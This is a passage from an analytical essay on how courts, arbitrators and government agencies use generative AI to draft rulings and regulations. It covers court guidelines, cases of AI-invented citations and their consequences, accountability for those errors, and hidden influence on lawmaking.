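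A more personal duty comes from the *Morgan* cases, four Supreme Court decisions between 1936 and 1941 about the fees the Secretary of Agriculture had set for livestock dealers to charge at the Kansas City stockyards. In 1936 the Court held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the Secretary had to consider the evidence, though assistants could sift and analyse it for him. It later emerged that he had read parts of the bulky record, read the dealers' written arguments and discussed the case with officials. In 1941 the Court held that nobody should have questioned him about this, just as nobody may question judges about how they reached a decision.

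Together these rules leave a gap that AI could widen. Courts check that the written reasons deal with the evidence and the obvious alternatives, and presume that the official considered them. A model can easily add a paragraph on an airbags-only rule to a draft. The agency would then appear to have weighed that alternative even if nobody there had, and challengers could not normally ask whether anyone did. Courts make exceptions for bad faith. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question from the census because it found that the Commerce Secretary's stated reason, enforcing voting rights, was contrived. But that finding relied on emails and other records of how the decision was made, and an agency that generates its reasons in a private chat may not keep such records.

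These rules apply to agencies. Judges who sign poor reasons are less likely to be reversed than agencies, because an appeal court can usually uphold a trial judge's correct result on different grounds. Courts have started to set their own limits on what judges may hand to AI.

### Where Quebec, the EU and Pakistan draw the line

Quebec's four levels of court adopted joint guidelines on generative AI in the late summer of 2026. According to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026), their work had become more urgent in March, when La Presse reported that a judge's decision cited cases that did not exist. A month later, a Superior Court judge annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on invented authorities. The Tribune's *AI’s use in legal decisions poses major risks* reports his view that an arbitrator cannot delegate the decision.

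The text, Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, is a set of recommendations, but some of its wording is absolute. Judges must not use AI if the purpose or effect is to determine the outcome, assess credibility, interpret disputed facts or formulate the reasons for a decision. They may consider using it, with full checking, for a short list of supporting tasks:

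- correcting, rephrasing or translating text they have already written
- administrative work unconnected with legal reasoning
- a chronology of facts that the judge has already identified
- a strictly descriptive summary of a document or testimony
- finding information within a specified document, as opposed to searching the open web

The permission to rephrase excludes draft judgments, so a judge may ask a chatbot to polish a speech but not a paragraph of a ruling. This is partly for confidentiality, since the guidelines also advise judges not to give AI tools draft judgments, notes on current cases or legally protected information. According to an optional checklist at the end, very little material from a judge's deliberations falls outside these categories, so in practice this is close to a ban for pending cases. The Canadian Judicial Council (2024), by contrast, treats asking an assistant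 to proofread a draft decision as ordinary support.

The courts distinguish between two kinds of selection. Descriptive selection reproduces what a witness said, in what order, so that anyone can check it against the source. Normative selection determines what is relevant, decisive or credible, and belongs to the judge alone. The distinction is clear for a chronology but not for a summary, because reducing 300 pages of testimony to two requires some idea of what matters. The guidelines require judges to check every summary against their notes, the recording or the transcript. This would reveal omissions, but it takes up much of the time saved, and the guidelines acknowledge that it may cancel out the gains.

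The checklist also covers anchoring, with questions about whether the judge formed an analysis before consulting the tool, kept a record of that analysis, and avoided using generated text as the starting point for the reasons. These questions fit the experimental evidence better than a general instruction to exercise judgement, but the checklist is not binding.

Less than a year earlier, the Superior Court had been more permissive. Millán (2025), in *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project*, reported that about 20 judges could use AI in a closed test for research, translation and draft judgments, but not for deliberation. The Superior Court of Quebec's *Artificial intelligence governance framework* describes the pilot as supporting specified tasks without automating legal reasoning. The 2026 guidelines move the limit on AI use from the decision to the text of the reasons. They were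 written for courts without an approved tool of their own, and the courts expect to revise them.

The European Union's AI Act regulates the tools judges use more than the judges themselves. It classes as high-risk any system intended to help a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. Such systems may be sold and used, but their makers must manage risks, keep records and design them for human oversight, taking automation bias into account. According to the preamble, the final decision must remain a human activity. Systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, improve finished human work or prepare for an assessment can fall outside the high-risk category. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed those for courts to 2 December 2027, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review,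 July 2026).

The Act is hard to apply to the most common practice, a judge using a general chatbot. The chatbot's maker did not intend it for courts, so the category may not cover it until somebody repurposes it for judging, and that person may then take on the maker's duties. The Act also does not require a judge to write or even outline the reasons. The US federal courts' interim guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions but does not define how much writing those functions include.

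Pakistan's JudgeGPT is the most permissive of the three systems in practice because the judiciary itself supplies a tool that can draft. The table shows where all three fall on the scale of AI assistance.

| Step | Quebec's guidelines | EU AI Act | JudgeGPT in Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rephrasing | Allowed for the judge's own text, except draft judgments | Usually outside the high-risk category | Training encourages it |
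| 2. Finding sources | Only within documents the judge specifies | High-risk if the tool is meant for legal research by courts | A main use, though training discourages open-ended questions |
| 3. Summarising the record | Descriptive summaries only | High-risk if the tool helps to interpret facts | Training encourages it |
| 4. Drafting from an outline | Descriptive or background passages only | High-risk if the tool helps to apply the law | Possible, though training favours smaller tasks |
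| 5. Drafting the reasons | Ruled out | High-risk but allowed | Possible, though training favours smaller tasks |
| 6. Proposing the outcome | Ruled out | High-risk but allowed, if a person decides | Not one of the main uses |

### A procedural order and a custody ruling

Suppose a company's lawyer asks for fourteen more days to file an expert report, the other side agrees, and the trial is months away. The judge grants the request in a three-sentence order. Quebec's guidelines contain no exception for such routine orders, so the judge has to write it personally or use a standard form. Under the EU Act, a tool that only fills in such orders could count as performing a narrow procedural task. A judge in Pakistan could ask JudgeGPT to draft the order.

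The argument from deliberation gives little support to Quebec's answer here, because writing three uncontested sentences does not test a judge's reasoning. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) recommends starting with simple cases like this and leaving complex ones until the methods improve. A ban without exceptions does spare judges from deciding which orders are routine. Even a fourteen-day delay can do harm if it pushes a hearing past the date when a witness leaves the country. But courts have long used standard forms for this work, and a form cannot invent a reason as generative AI can.

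Suppose separated parents disagree about where their nine-year-old daughter should live. The mother has a job offer 400 kilometres away, the father sees the girl every week, and each accuses the other of lying about an argument the girl witnessed. By law, the judge must do what is best for the child, but no rule fixes how much a better income counts against weekly visits. According to Linna and Linna, AI is least reliable at judging evidence and at applying the burden of proof and open standards like this one. Even if later models handle these tasks well, they could write a persuasive opinion for either parent, so the judge would learn little from being convinced by the one she requested.

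Quebec's guidelines rule out using AI to write the reasons in this case, and probably to summarize the file as well, since a summary would identify the child. That is defensible, but the EU and Pakistani approaches allow a middle course that could also protect the family. Before asking for any draft, the judge would write a page in her own words stating which parent she believes about the argument, why the move is or is not better for the girl, and what she would say to the parent who loses. She could then ask a model to criticize the page, revise it, and have the model turn it into a full opinion, which would be step 4, not step 5. She could check that draft against her page and cut any reason that had not been hers.

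A judge who decides for the mother but cannot write the part of the ruling addressed to the father has found the weakness in her decision while she can still change it.

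## Who answers for errors, and whether the document stands

In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges whose staff had used AI issued rulings with invented quotations and other mistakes that nobody had caught in time. Both judges withdrew their rulings after the losing lawyers pointed out the errors. When this happens, someone has to decide who answers for the error and whether the document keeps its force.

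### The parts of accountability

In a 2007 article, Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, describes accountability as explaining one's conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. He calls those others the forum, which may be an appeal court, a parliament, an employer or the press. To find out whether anyone is accountable for an error in an official text, one can therefore ask who must explain what conduct, to whom, and with what possible consequences.

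Even without AI, these parts can occur separately, because a court may fully correct a judge's error without anyone facing a personal penalty. When a judge misreads a statute, the written reasons already explain the decision, and an appeal court can examine them and reverse the ruling. The judge usually loses nothing, since litigants cannot sue American judges for damages over their rulings and only Congress can remove a federal judge from office. The law protects judges in this way so that they can rule against powerful people without fear.

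Some philosophers think that AI also produces errors for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias called this the responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that people are responsible for a machine only as far as they can predict and control it, and that a machine that learns may do things neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. If a ruling cites a case that a chatbot invented, for example, everyone involved has some excuse. The company that built the chatbot did not choose the case and could not have predicted it. The intern who asked the chatbot for research thought the case was real, and the judge trusted the intern.

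These excuses are weak when the error is an invented case. Courts have been fining lawyers for citing such cases since 2023, so people who work in courts know the risk. Anyone with a legal database can check in a minute or two whether a case exists, so skipping that check is ordinary carelessness. Responsibility is harder to assign when a reasonable check would miss the error. Suppose a model condenses 400 pages of testimony and leaves out the one answer in which a witness corrected herself. The judge compares a tenth of the summary with the transcript and finds that part accurate. She has arguably done nothing wrong, yet a party loses because of the omission. The court can still owe that party a correction, because a duty to repair a mistake does not depend on blame.

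The opposite danger is that somebody takes blame they do not deserve. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish called this the moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although the autopilot had disconnected and suddenly left them to fly by hand in conditions for which years of automation had given them little practice.

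A benefits officer who had to approve eighty AI-drafted decisions a day would have about six minutes for each. If one were badly wrong, the agency could point to her signature. A rule that the signer is always responsible formally makes someone answerable for every error, but it may do so by blaming her for failures she had little power to prevent.

### The Neals and Wingate orders

Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges in October 2025 to ask whether AI had caused their errors. They replied through the federal courts' administrative office (Neals, 2025; Wingate, 2025). Neals sits in New Jersey and Wingate in Mississippi, and their cases were unrelated. The table combines their letters with details from ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* and Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges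 accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026).

| | Neals | Wingate |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 30 June 2025: let a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix go ahead | 20 July 2025: temporarily blocked a Mississippi law |
| Use of AI | A law student working as an intern did research with ChatGPT, without permission | A law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to pull together public documents from the case for a draft |
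| Errors | Misstated outcomes of cases; invented quotations from rulings and from the defendants | Wrong names for the parties; allegations that were not in the complaint |
| Who noticed | CorMedix's lawyer, on 22 July | The defendants, who asked for a correction |
| Withdrawal | 23 July | Replaced on 23 July |
| New checks | A written ban on generative AI in research and drafting; more review of drafts | A second clerk reviews every draft; staff print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it |

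Both judges said that drafts in their chambers normally go through several levels of review, including software that checks citations. In each case, they said, somebody had mistakenly put an early draft with AI-generated errors on the court's public docket. But neither letter explains who posted the draft or whether the judge had read it. A forum would need to know this, because a judge who never saw the text made a different mistake from one who read it and missed the errors.

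The two letters also share some nearly identical sentences, such as one saying that a draft "should have never been docketed". The judges probably used a common template or the same adviser. That is normal for official correspondence but slightly awkward here, because Grassley wanted each judge's own account of a text that somebody else had prepared.

Neals called the incident "unforeseeable", but he had already told his staff not to use generative AI for research or drafting, so he had foreseen something like it. He had no way to find out whether they obeyed. In August, Wingate had described his order's errors as "clerical", and he later explained to Grassley that he meant a failure to confirm information, not an error in legal reasoning. "Clerical" is a generous description, because a judge has to weigh the challengers' allegations before blocking a law, which makes invented allegations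 more serious than typing mistakes.

Both judges took the faulty versions off the public docket so that nobody would cite them. The aim was reasonable, but removing them made it harder for outsiders to judge what had gone wrong. Readers can now find Wingate's first order only as an attachment to a later motion in the case.

### Who paid a price

Grassley commended both judges for acknowledging their mistakes and promised further oversight, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Before the judges replied, law professors had told Law360 that neither was likely to face discipline (*Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use*). The judges wrote that they had taken "appropriate action" over the conduct of the intern and the clerk, but did not say what the action was. The intern's law school told Neals that the student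 had broken its policy.

The errors also burdened the parties. CorMedix's lawyers had to trace them and write to the judge, though they did not ask him to reconsider. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that his corrected opinion in late August reached the same result. The judges themselves mainly suffered damage to their reputations.

Neals's intern was only partly a moral crumple zone. The intern chose to use ChatGPT, broke a rule and told nobody, so some blame is fair. But the error reached the public because somebody released an unreviewed opinion, and preventing that was the judge's job. Neals acknowledged both failures, though press coverage concentrated on the intern. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) opens with a judge blaming an intern and banning the technology.

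The article also quotes judges and professors who thought the ban was an overreaction. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California who uses AI for some first drafts of orders, warned that interns now arrive having learned to write with it. A ban works only if they know about it and obey it. Wingate's remedy, which requires a clerk to print every case from Westlaw, is better because it exposes nonexistent cases even if nobody admits to using AI. It will catch a real case that the draft misdescribes only if the second clerk reads the case.

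Lawyers face harsher treatment than judges. In November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had been dishonest about citing four invented cases, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). The court was also punishing her for neglecting clients and other misconduct, so the comparison with the judges is not exact. Some of the difference is justified, because a power to discipline judges for what they write could be used to punish unpopular rulings.

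Michelle Hinchey, a New York state senator, introduced a bill in November 2026 that would make it misconduct for a judge to issue an order containing "fabricated legal authority", meaning statutes or cases that do not exist. The bill would not forbid judges to use AI, the Queens Daily Eagle reports. The State Commission on Judicial Conduct, which can already admonish judges publicly or remove them, would decide how culpable the judge was, whether the fabrication had affected the outcome and what sanction to impose. Hinchey plans to push for the bill in the 2027 session and believes it would be the first such law in the country.

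The bill would provide a forum with the power to investigate and punish, which the Neals and Wingate cases lacked. Its narrow ground also protects judicial independence fairly well, because whether a case exists is not a matter of legal opinion. But the ground is so narrow that a New York judge who made errors of fact like Wingate's, which included invented allegations and wrong names, might escape discipline. So might a judge who signed a draft that misdescribed a real case, the error that AI tools with access to a legal database are more likely to make. The commission would also have to decide how culpable a judge is for trusting a clerk, which will be the usual situation if clerks use AI more than judges do.

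### Accurate, valid and legitimate

Disciplining a judge doesn't help the person who lost because of the error, and who wants to know whether the ruling stands. A document is accurate if what it states about the facts and the law is true, valid if it has legal force, and legitimate if people have good reason to accept it as rightly made. It can have any of these qualities without the others. Neals's first opinion was inaccurate, but it had legal force for 23 days until he withdrew it, and the result stayed the same after the correction. The Porto Alegre ordinance was valid, but the secrecy about ChatGPT gave councillors a reason to doubt that they had made it properly.

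In the Superior Court of Quebec's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Judge Martin Sheehan had to separate the question of who answers for errors from the question of whether the document stands. Osman, a company that provides residential care for adults, claimed about $1.2 million from a public health authority for 23 months without payment. Its contract allowed 90 days for written notice of a disagreement, but the notice came nearly three years after the authority refused to pay. The parties chose an arbitrator, a private decision-maker, who held a half-day hearing and dismissed the claim as too late in August 2025.

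Quebec courts may not review whether an arbitrator was right. They can annul an award only on the grounds listed in the law, and legal error is not one of them. Osman and its trade association first argued that the award was contrary to public policy because a contract may not shorten the three-year limit for bringing a lawsuit. Sheehan rejected this argument because the Court of Appeal had already accepted, in a construction dispute with a 120-day deadline, that a contract may require early notice of a claim. The arbitrator's result was therefore at least defensible.

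The other argument succeeded. The arbitrator had supported his reasoning with an article by a legal scholar, three court decisions and an arbitral award, none of which existed. The decisions' reference numbers looked genuine but belonged to unrelated cases. He had cited no other authorities for his own conclusions, since the remaining references appeared in summaries of the parties' arguments.

The health authority objected that using AI was not a listed ground for annulment. Sheehan agreed, but said that failing to follow the agreed procedure is. He reasoned that people who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's own decision, so an arbitrator who hands the decision to someone or something else breaks the procedure. He also quoted the Court of Appeal to support the idea that writing reasons tests a decision. The authority then argued that he needed expert evidence to find that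 the arbitrator had used AI. He replied that he only had to find it more likely than not, and that the false reference numbers were enough to show this.

Sheehan then considered how serious the breach was, whether it damaged the integrity of the process and how much it affected the award. Because the invented sources were central to the reasoning, a party could reasonably believe that checking them would have led the arbitrator to reconsider. He annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. He added that an award might stand if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a less important point.

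He also compared AI with the people who already help decision-makers. Judges and arbitrators may use research assistants, clerks and translators, and may consult colleagues, as long as they remain responsible for the drafting and nobody could conclude that a third party had taken it over. *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award*, a summary by the Canadian law firm BLG, extends this to tribunal secretaries, who assist arbitrators. Under this comparison, it is wrong to hand over the drafting to either a person or a machine.

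The weakest step is the one Sheehan considered inevitable, inferring from the fake sources that the arbitrator had delegated his reasoning. Five invented sources are strong evidence that nobody checked them, but much weaker evidence about who did the reasoning. The arbitrator could have reasoned for himself, asked a chatbot only for supporting authorities (step 2 on the scale of AI assistance) and failed to check them. That would be careless, but the decision would still be his.

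Sheehan also awarded costs, which the losing side normally pays in Quebec. The losing side was the health authority, which had a defensible case, had won the arbitration and had not written the award. As in the Neals case, part of the cost of the error fell on someone who did not make it.

### When a party's lawyer supplies the fake cases

In a Georgia divorce case, the invented authorities seem to have come from one of the parties. A woman asked a trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before serving the lawsuit by published notice. The judge refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. According to Akron Legal News (2025), the appeal judges said the husband's lawyer appeared to have prepared the order, a common practice in American trial courts. On appeal, the lawyer cited eleven more authorities that were invented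 or irrelevant, and used one of the fakes to support a request for legal fees.

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a wife argued that a trial court's order was "void on its face" because it relied on fake authorities. The Court of Appeals of Georgia set the order aside, sent the case back for a new hearing and fined the husband's lawyer for a frivolous motion. The only consequence for the trial judge, who had signed the order without noticing the fake authorities, was that the case came back.

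The older cases on copied judgments, such as *Anderson v. Bessemer City*, allow judges to sign reasons that a party wrote, on the assumption that the lawyer who drafted them did not invent the law. In another Georgia court, Judge Emadi's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (2026) has since extended her rules on AI and on certifying citations to the orders that lawyers draft for her to sign. This puts a duty on the lawyer who drafts the order, though a judge who relies on the certificate still has not read the cases.

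### The annulled conviction in Chubut

The hardest case so far comes from Chubut, a province in southern Argentina. In June 2025 a judge sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery. The defence had challenged the main evidence, which was security-camera footage and an expert's comparison of the footage with the man and his car. In the line above the section of the ruling that rejected those challenges, the appeal judges found a sentence that the trial judge had evidently copied from a chatbot by accident. The Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025) quotes the sentence, which reads roughly in English, "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

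The appeal judges annulled the conviction on their own initiative and ordered a new trial, without deciding the defence's complaints about the evidence. They relied on the *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025), which the province's top court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, had issued six months earlier. These rules allow judges to use AI tools if they anonymise personal data, keep effective human control and review the output critically. The appeal judges accepted that the ruling appeared to give reasons, but they could not verify how the judge had arrived at them.

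The prosecutors appealed, and in March 2026 the top court reversed the annulment in the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. The argument runs as follows:

1. The law allows a court to annul a judgment only if an irregularity seriously affected a constitutional guarantee or caused a party concrete harm.
2. The AI rules bind judges, but they do not create a new ground for annulment.
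3. Courts review the reasons a judge publishes. Deliberation is secret, so a judge need not document the tools or materials behind a decision.
4. The judge who signs is fully answerable for the content.
5. A leftover phrase and doubt about how the judge wrote the text do not prove that AI replaced his judgement or that the defendant suffered harm.

The top court ordered a new panel of appeal judges to decide the defence's complaints. The court also opened an ethics investigation, according to AI Incident Database's *Raúl Amelio Payalef*.

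The leftover phrase proves little. The word "re-edited" suggests that the model was reworking an existing text, but either the judge (step 1) or the model (step 5) may have written that text. The first and third points together create a problem, because a defendant has to show harm, and the evidence he would need is in a process that the court has declared secret. He is still protected by other judges, who will examine whether the footage and the expert's report justify the conviction. If that evidence is insufficient, he can win without mentioning AI, and if it is sufficient, the use of AI has done him little harm.

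Osman had no such protection, because nobody can appeal an arbitrator's award on its merits. The Quebec and Chubut decisions are therefore easier to reconcile than they look. Sheehan noted that on an ordinary appeal a court might uphold a correct decision despite a faulty procedure. How a decision was made matters most to the parties when no court can check the decision itself. Invented sources also matter, because they gave Sheehan something he could check, whereas the top court in Chubut mentions none.

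Giammalva Bonfigli's *Copiar y pegar* contrasts the annulment in Chubut with a 2024 decision in which Colombia's Constitutional Court accepted a judge's use of generative AI under certain conditions. Both courts relied on the principle of the natural judge, the right to a decision from the judge whom the law assigned to the case. The principle entitles a criminal defendant to a particular decision-maker, as the choice of arbitrator does for the parties to a contract.

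### Statutes and regulations with invented sources

Courts are much less willing to annul statutes because of how they were drafted. Legislators do not usually have to give reasons, so there is no official reasoning for a fake source to undermine. Under *Field v. Clark* (1892), American federal courts accept a bill signed by the presiding officers of both houses as proof that Congress passed it. In *Pickin v British Railways Board* (1974), British judges refused to investigate whether Parliament had been misled. When an ordinary economic law is challenged as irrational, American courts ask only whether any conceivable facts could support it, and *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) allows legislators to rely on speculation without evidence. If a legislature passes a law because of a study that does not exist, the remedy is for legislators to repeal it or for voters to replace them.

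The European Union is a partial exception, since its treaties require EU laws to state their reasons, and the Court of Justice can annul a law for inadequate reasons. An invented source can also cause problems in the binding text. If a statute required water meters to meet the standards in an earlier act that did not exist, judges would have to work out what the clause meant, and might conclude that it imposed no requirement.

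Regulations are more vulnerable because agencies have to defend their reasons. Suppose the US Transportation Department issues a scooter safety rule based on five studies, and a manufacturer discovers that two of them do not exist. The manufacturer could argue that the rule is arbitrary, since under *State Farm* an agency's explanation has to fit the evidence. It could also argue that the public had no proper chance to comment, because US appeals courts have long expected agencies to disclose the studies behind a proposal, and nobody can check the methods of a study that was never done. Under *Chenery*, the department could not defend the rule in court by substituting better studies.

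The department would reply that the three real studies are enough. Under federal law, judges must consider whether an error did any harm, so the result would depend largely on how heavily the department's explanation relied on the fake studies, much as the result did in Sheehan's case. Even if the manufacturer won, the judges might leave the rule in force while the department corrected it, as they sometimes do when cancelling a rule would be disruptive.

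In May 2025 the Make America Healthy Again Commission, a group of senior US officials led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on chronic disease in children. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies the report cited did not exist. One epidemiologist was listed as an author of a paper she had not written. The White House replaced the report with a corrected version, and its press secretary attributed the problem to "formatting issues". In Bovens's terms, this was a correction but hardly an explanation, because formatting errors do not produce citations to nonexistent studies. The report had no legal force, so nobody could ask a court to annul it. But an agency that relied on such a report to make a regulation would bring the invented sources into a document that people can challenge.

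### "The human remains responsible"

Most official policies on AI state, in some form, that the people who use it are responsible for the resulting work. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) reminds judges and staff in its interim guidance that they are accountable for all work they do with AI's help. *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) quotes the District of Columbia courts' policy that any use of AI is "the responsibility of the user in all aspects".

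The formula does rule out the excuse that the model made the mistake, give a person a reason to check, and make clear to the injured party whom to approach. It also keeps the duty to correct the document with someone who has the power to do so, as in the case of Neals, who was the only one who could withdraw his opinion.

The District of Columbia holds the user of AI responsible. In Neals's chambers, a student used the AI and a judge adopted the document, so a rule that named only the user would blame the most junior person involved. The federal guidance avoids this by also covering whoever approves the use of AI. A better rule would make the adopter answer for the document, and the user answer to the adopter for how they prepared it.

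Holding someone responsible for a draft also does little good unless they have time to check it. Suppose an opinion cites forty cases, and a careful reader needs ten minutes for each to confirm that it exists, is still good law and supports the sentence that cites it. Checking them all would take nearly seven hours, though a model can write the draft in a few minutes. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, told Bloomberg Government that after releasing a 130-page ruling he had written in the traditional way, he had an AI tool draft findings of fact from the public documents in the case. He estimated that AI could have cut the time from ten months to two, including making sure the draft was valid. That saving depends on keeping the time for checking, which he would lose if the court responded by giving him five times as many cases.

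The person who checks a draft also needs to know the subject, because automation bias makes fluent text easy to accept. A clerk who has never researched a question may not notice that the leading case is missing. Neals and Wingate both noted that their citation-checking tools now contain AI, so their clerks have to verify the tools' results as well.

Finally, the signer needs records of how the document was drafted. An official can accept full responsibility for an error and still be unable to explain it, which leaves those reviewing the error with little evidence to judge. Chubut's top court makes the signing judge answer for everything in the ruling but does not require him to keep any account of how he produced it. This protects the secrecy of his deliberations but leaves a judge who did nothing wrong without proof. If the arbitrator in Quebec did reason for himself and use a chatbot only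 to find citations, dated notes of his own analysis would have been his best answer to the charge that he had delegated the decision to it.

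## Hidden influence on laws and regulations

The loser of a court case has the ruling and a lawyer with a reason to check its citations. But statutes and regulations affect millions of people who never read them, so journalists, campaign groups and political opponents usually have to find out where a provision came from. Oversight is the ability of voters, legislators, courts and the press to find out what shaped a rule and to contest it. People who learn that a lobby wrote a law need a way to challenge it, and they can't make much use of a right to challenge unless they know what to object to.

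### Where outsiders can see in

An American bill usually starts with a sponsor's idea, which may come from a voter, a lobbyist, a party or another state's law. Staff or the legislature's drafting lawyers turn the idea into legal language. After the sponsor files the bill, a committee may hold hearings and amend it before the members vote. Outsiders can normally read each published version, watch the hearings and look up the votes, but they see little of what happened before filing. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies, does not cover Congress. Federal lobbyists must report their clients, income and the issues they work on, but not the wording they supply for bills.

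Federal regulations have a longer paper trail. Agency staff write a proposal and the reasons for it, and a White House office reviews the more important proposals before the public comments on them. Because agencies must give reasons, a court can examine the final version. Agencies are subject to the Freedom of Information Act, but an exemption lets them withhold drafts and internal advice. In both systems, outsiders know least about the drafting, the stage that AI is changing.

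### What governments planned, did and disclosed

In January 2026 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported that the US Transportation Department planned to write regulations with its own version of Google's Gemini. In December 2025 a presenter had told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. He gave it a topic from the audience, and it produced something resembling a notice of a proposed rule. One employee recalled that the document lacked the text of the rule itself, which goes into the Code of Federal Regulations. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, later told colleagues, "We want good enough," according to notes of the meeting. He said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should go from idea to White House review in 30 days.

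The department's use of AI so far is less clear. An employee said it had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule that was still unpublished. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" of a wider federal effort, but two senior technology officials doubted this, and one called it "very much a marketing thing". The department did not respond to ProPublica's questions. Tech Policy Press, which covers technology and democracy, concluded that models would be making the decisions. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because staff would still choose the topic and review the draft. But if a model writes most of a safety rule, its draft settles many questions that nobody thought to put in the prompt.

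Agencies seem to have gone further in using AI to repeal rules than to write new ones. *FAR from the APA*, a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog, describes SweetREX, a tool that an economics student built mainly on Gemini. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, used it to review more than a thousand sections of the housing department's regulations. It reportedly also wrote all the deregulation at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Staff who disagreed with one of the tool's recommendations had to explain why in writing, whereas normally the person proposing a change has to give reasons for it. This made agreeing less work than objecting, which is likely to make automation bias worse.

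The Education Department is also experimenting with AI in drafting regulations, according to McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* Outsiders have found it hard to learn more. Student Defense, a legal group that represents students, sued the department twice in autumn 2025 over AI and public comments, according to its *Oversight of the use of AI in Federal Rulemaking*. Its *Complaint* (2025) lists the records it wanted, including contracts, staff training materials and descriptions of the models. Student Defense (2026) announced new lawsuits in June after the department left five more records requests unanswered for about three months, well past the legal limit of 20 working days.

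A 2022 law requires agencies to publish inventories of how they use AI. The U.S. Department of Education's inventory has many entries under broad labels such as "Text Generation". For example, the office responsible for schools uses AI for policy analysis, sample paragraphs and drafts of memos. These entries don't show whether an AI-written memo ended up in a regulation. Other inventories are more specific. The Treasury reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft regulatory documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). Records released to Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, confirm that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses AI to pick guidance documents for repeal. The department has not disclosed which tools it uses or how staff prompt them.

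States buy drafting tools from private firms. Vulcan Technologies, founded in 2025, sells a system that searches laws, regulations and court decisions and proposes new text with citations. In July 2025 Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered all state agencies to use it in a drive to cut regulation by a third. FiscalNote sells a product that tracks bills, helps to draft them and estimates their chances of passing. The company has not disclosed which public bodies use it. McQue reports that Vulcan counted the Education Department among its customers, but a comment under McQue's article, signed by Vulcan's chief executive, denies this.

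The United Arab Emirates has been more open about its plans. In April 2025 it announced a system to draft laws, review existing ones, analyse court rulings and propose amendments in real time, under a new "regulatory intelligence office", according to Raconteur, a British business magazine. In 2026 Kolt still described it as a plan. Residents therefore know that AI may write their laws, but they have little means of contesting the result because the country has no elected legislature that can reject a law.

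### An older hidden drafter

Interest groups have long written "model bills", complete texts that a friendly legislator can file under their own name. In 2019 USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity compared state bills with known model bills by computer. They found that more than 10,000 bills over eight years were copied almost entirely from models, and that more than 2,100 of these had become law. A resolution on corporate taxes filed in Florida in 2011 still contained the mission statement of the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group in which companies and mostly conservative legislators write model bills together.

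Copying legal text is not always a problem. Lawyers from every state openly draft uniform laws on matters such as sales contracts, so that businesses can follow the same rules across the country. Hiding the source, as in medical ghostwriting, weakens oversight because voters can't weigh the interest behind the text.

Even a secret model bill has an author with a purpose. Reporters can match its wording to text on a lobby group's website and ask who paid for it, and a legislator who can't explain a clause can call the lobbyist who wrote it. An AI draft may be just as slanted, but the slant may come from unintended patterns in the training text, with no sponsor for a reporter to name or a legislator to question. The same slant can also recur wherever people use that model, including among legislators who would never accept a lobby's bill.

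### Three words in a tenancy bill

Suppose legislators in twenty American states each ask the same model for a bill that makes landlords return deposits within 30 days and penalises those who don't. In most of its drafts, a landlord who keeps the money "in bad faith" must pay the tenant double. Because of those three words, a tenant has to prove more than a missed deadline. She must also show that the landlord knew he had no right to the money, which is hard if he says the carpet needed replacing. Some real state laws have a condition like this and others don't, so the model has not made an error.

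Suppose a model includes a particular phrase in 80% of its drafts, and a quarter of the legislators who receive drafts with the phrase notice it and remove it. The company then releases a new version that includes the phrase in 20% of drafts.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with "in bad faith" | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Legislators who delete it | 4 | 1 |
| Bills filed with it | 12 | 3 |

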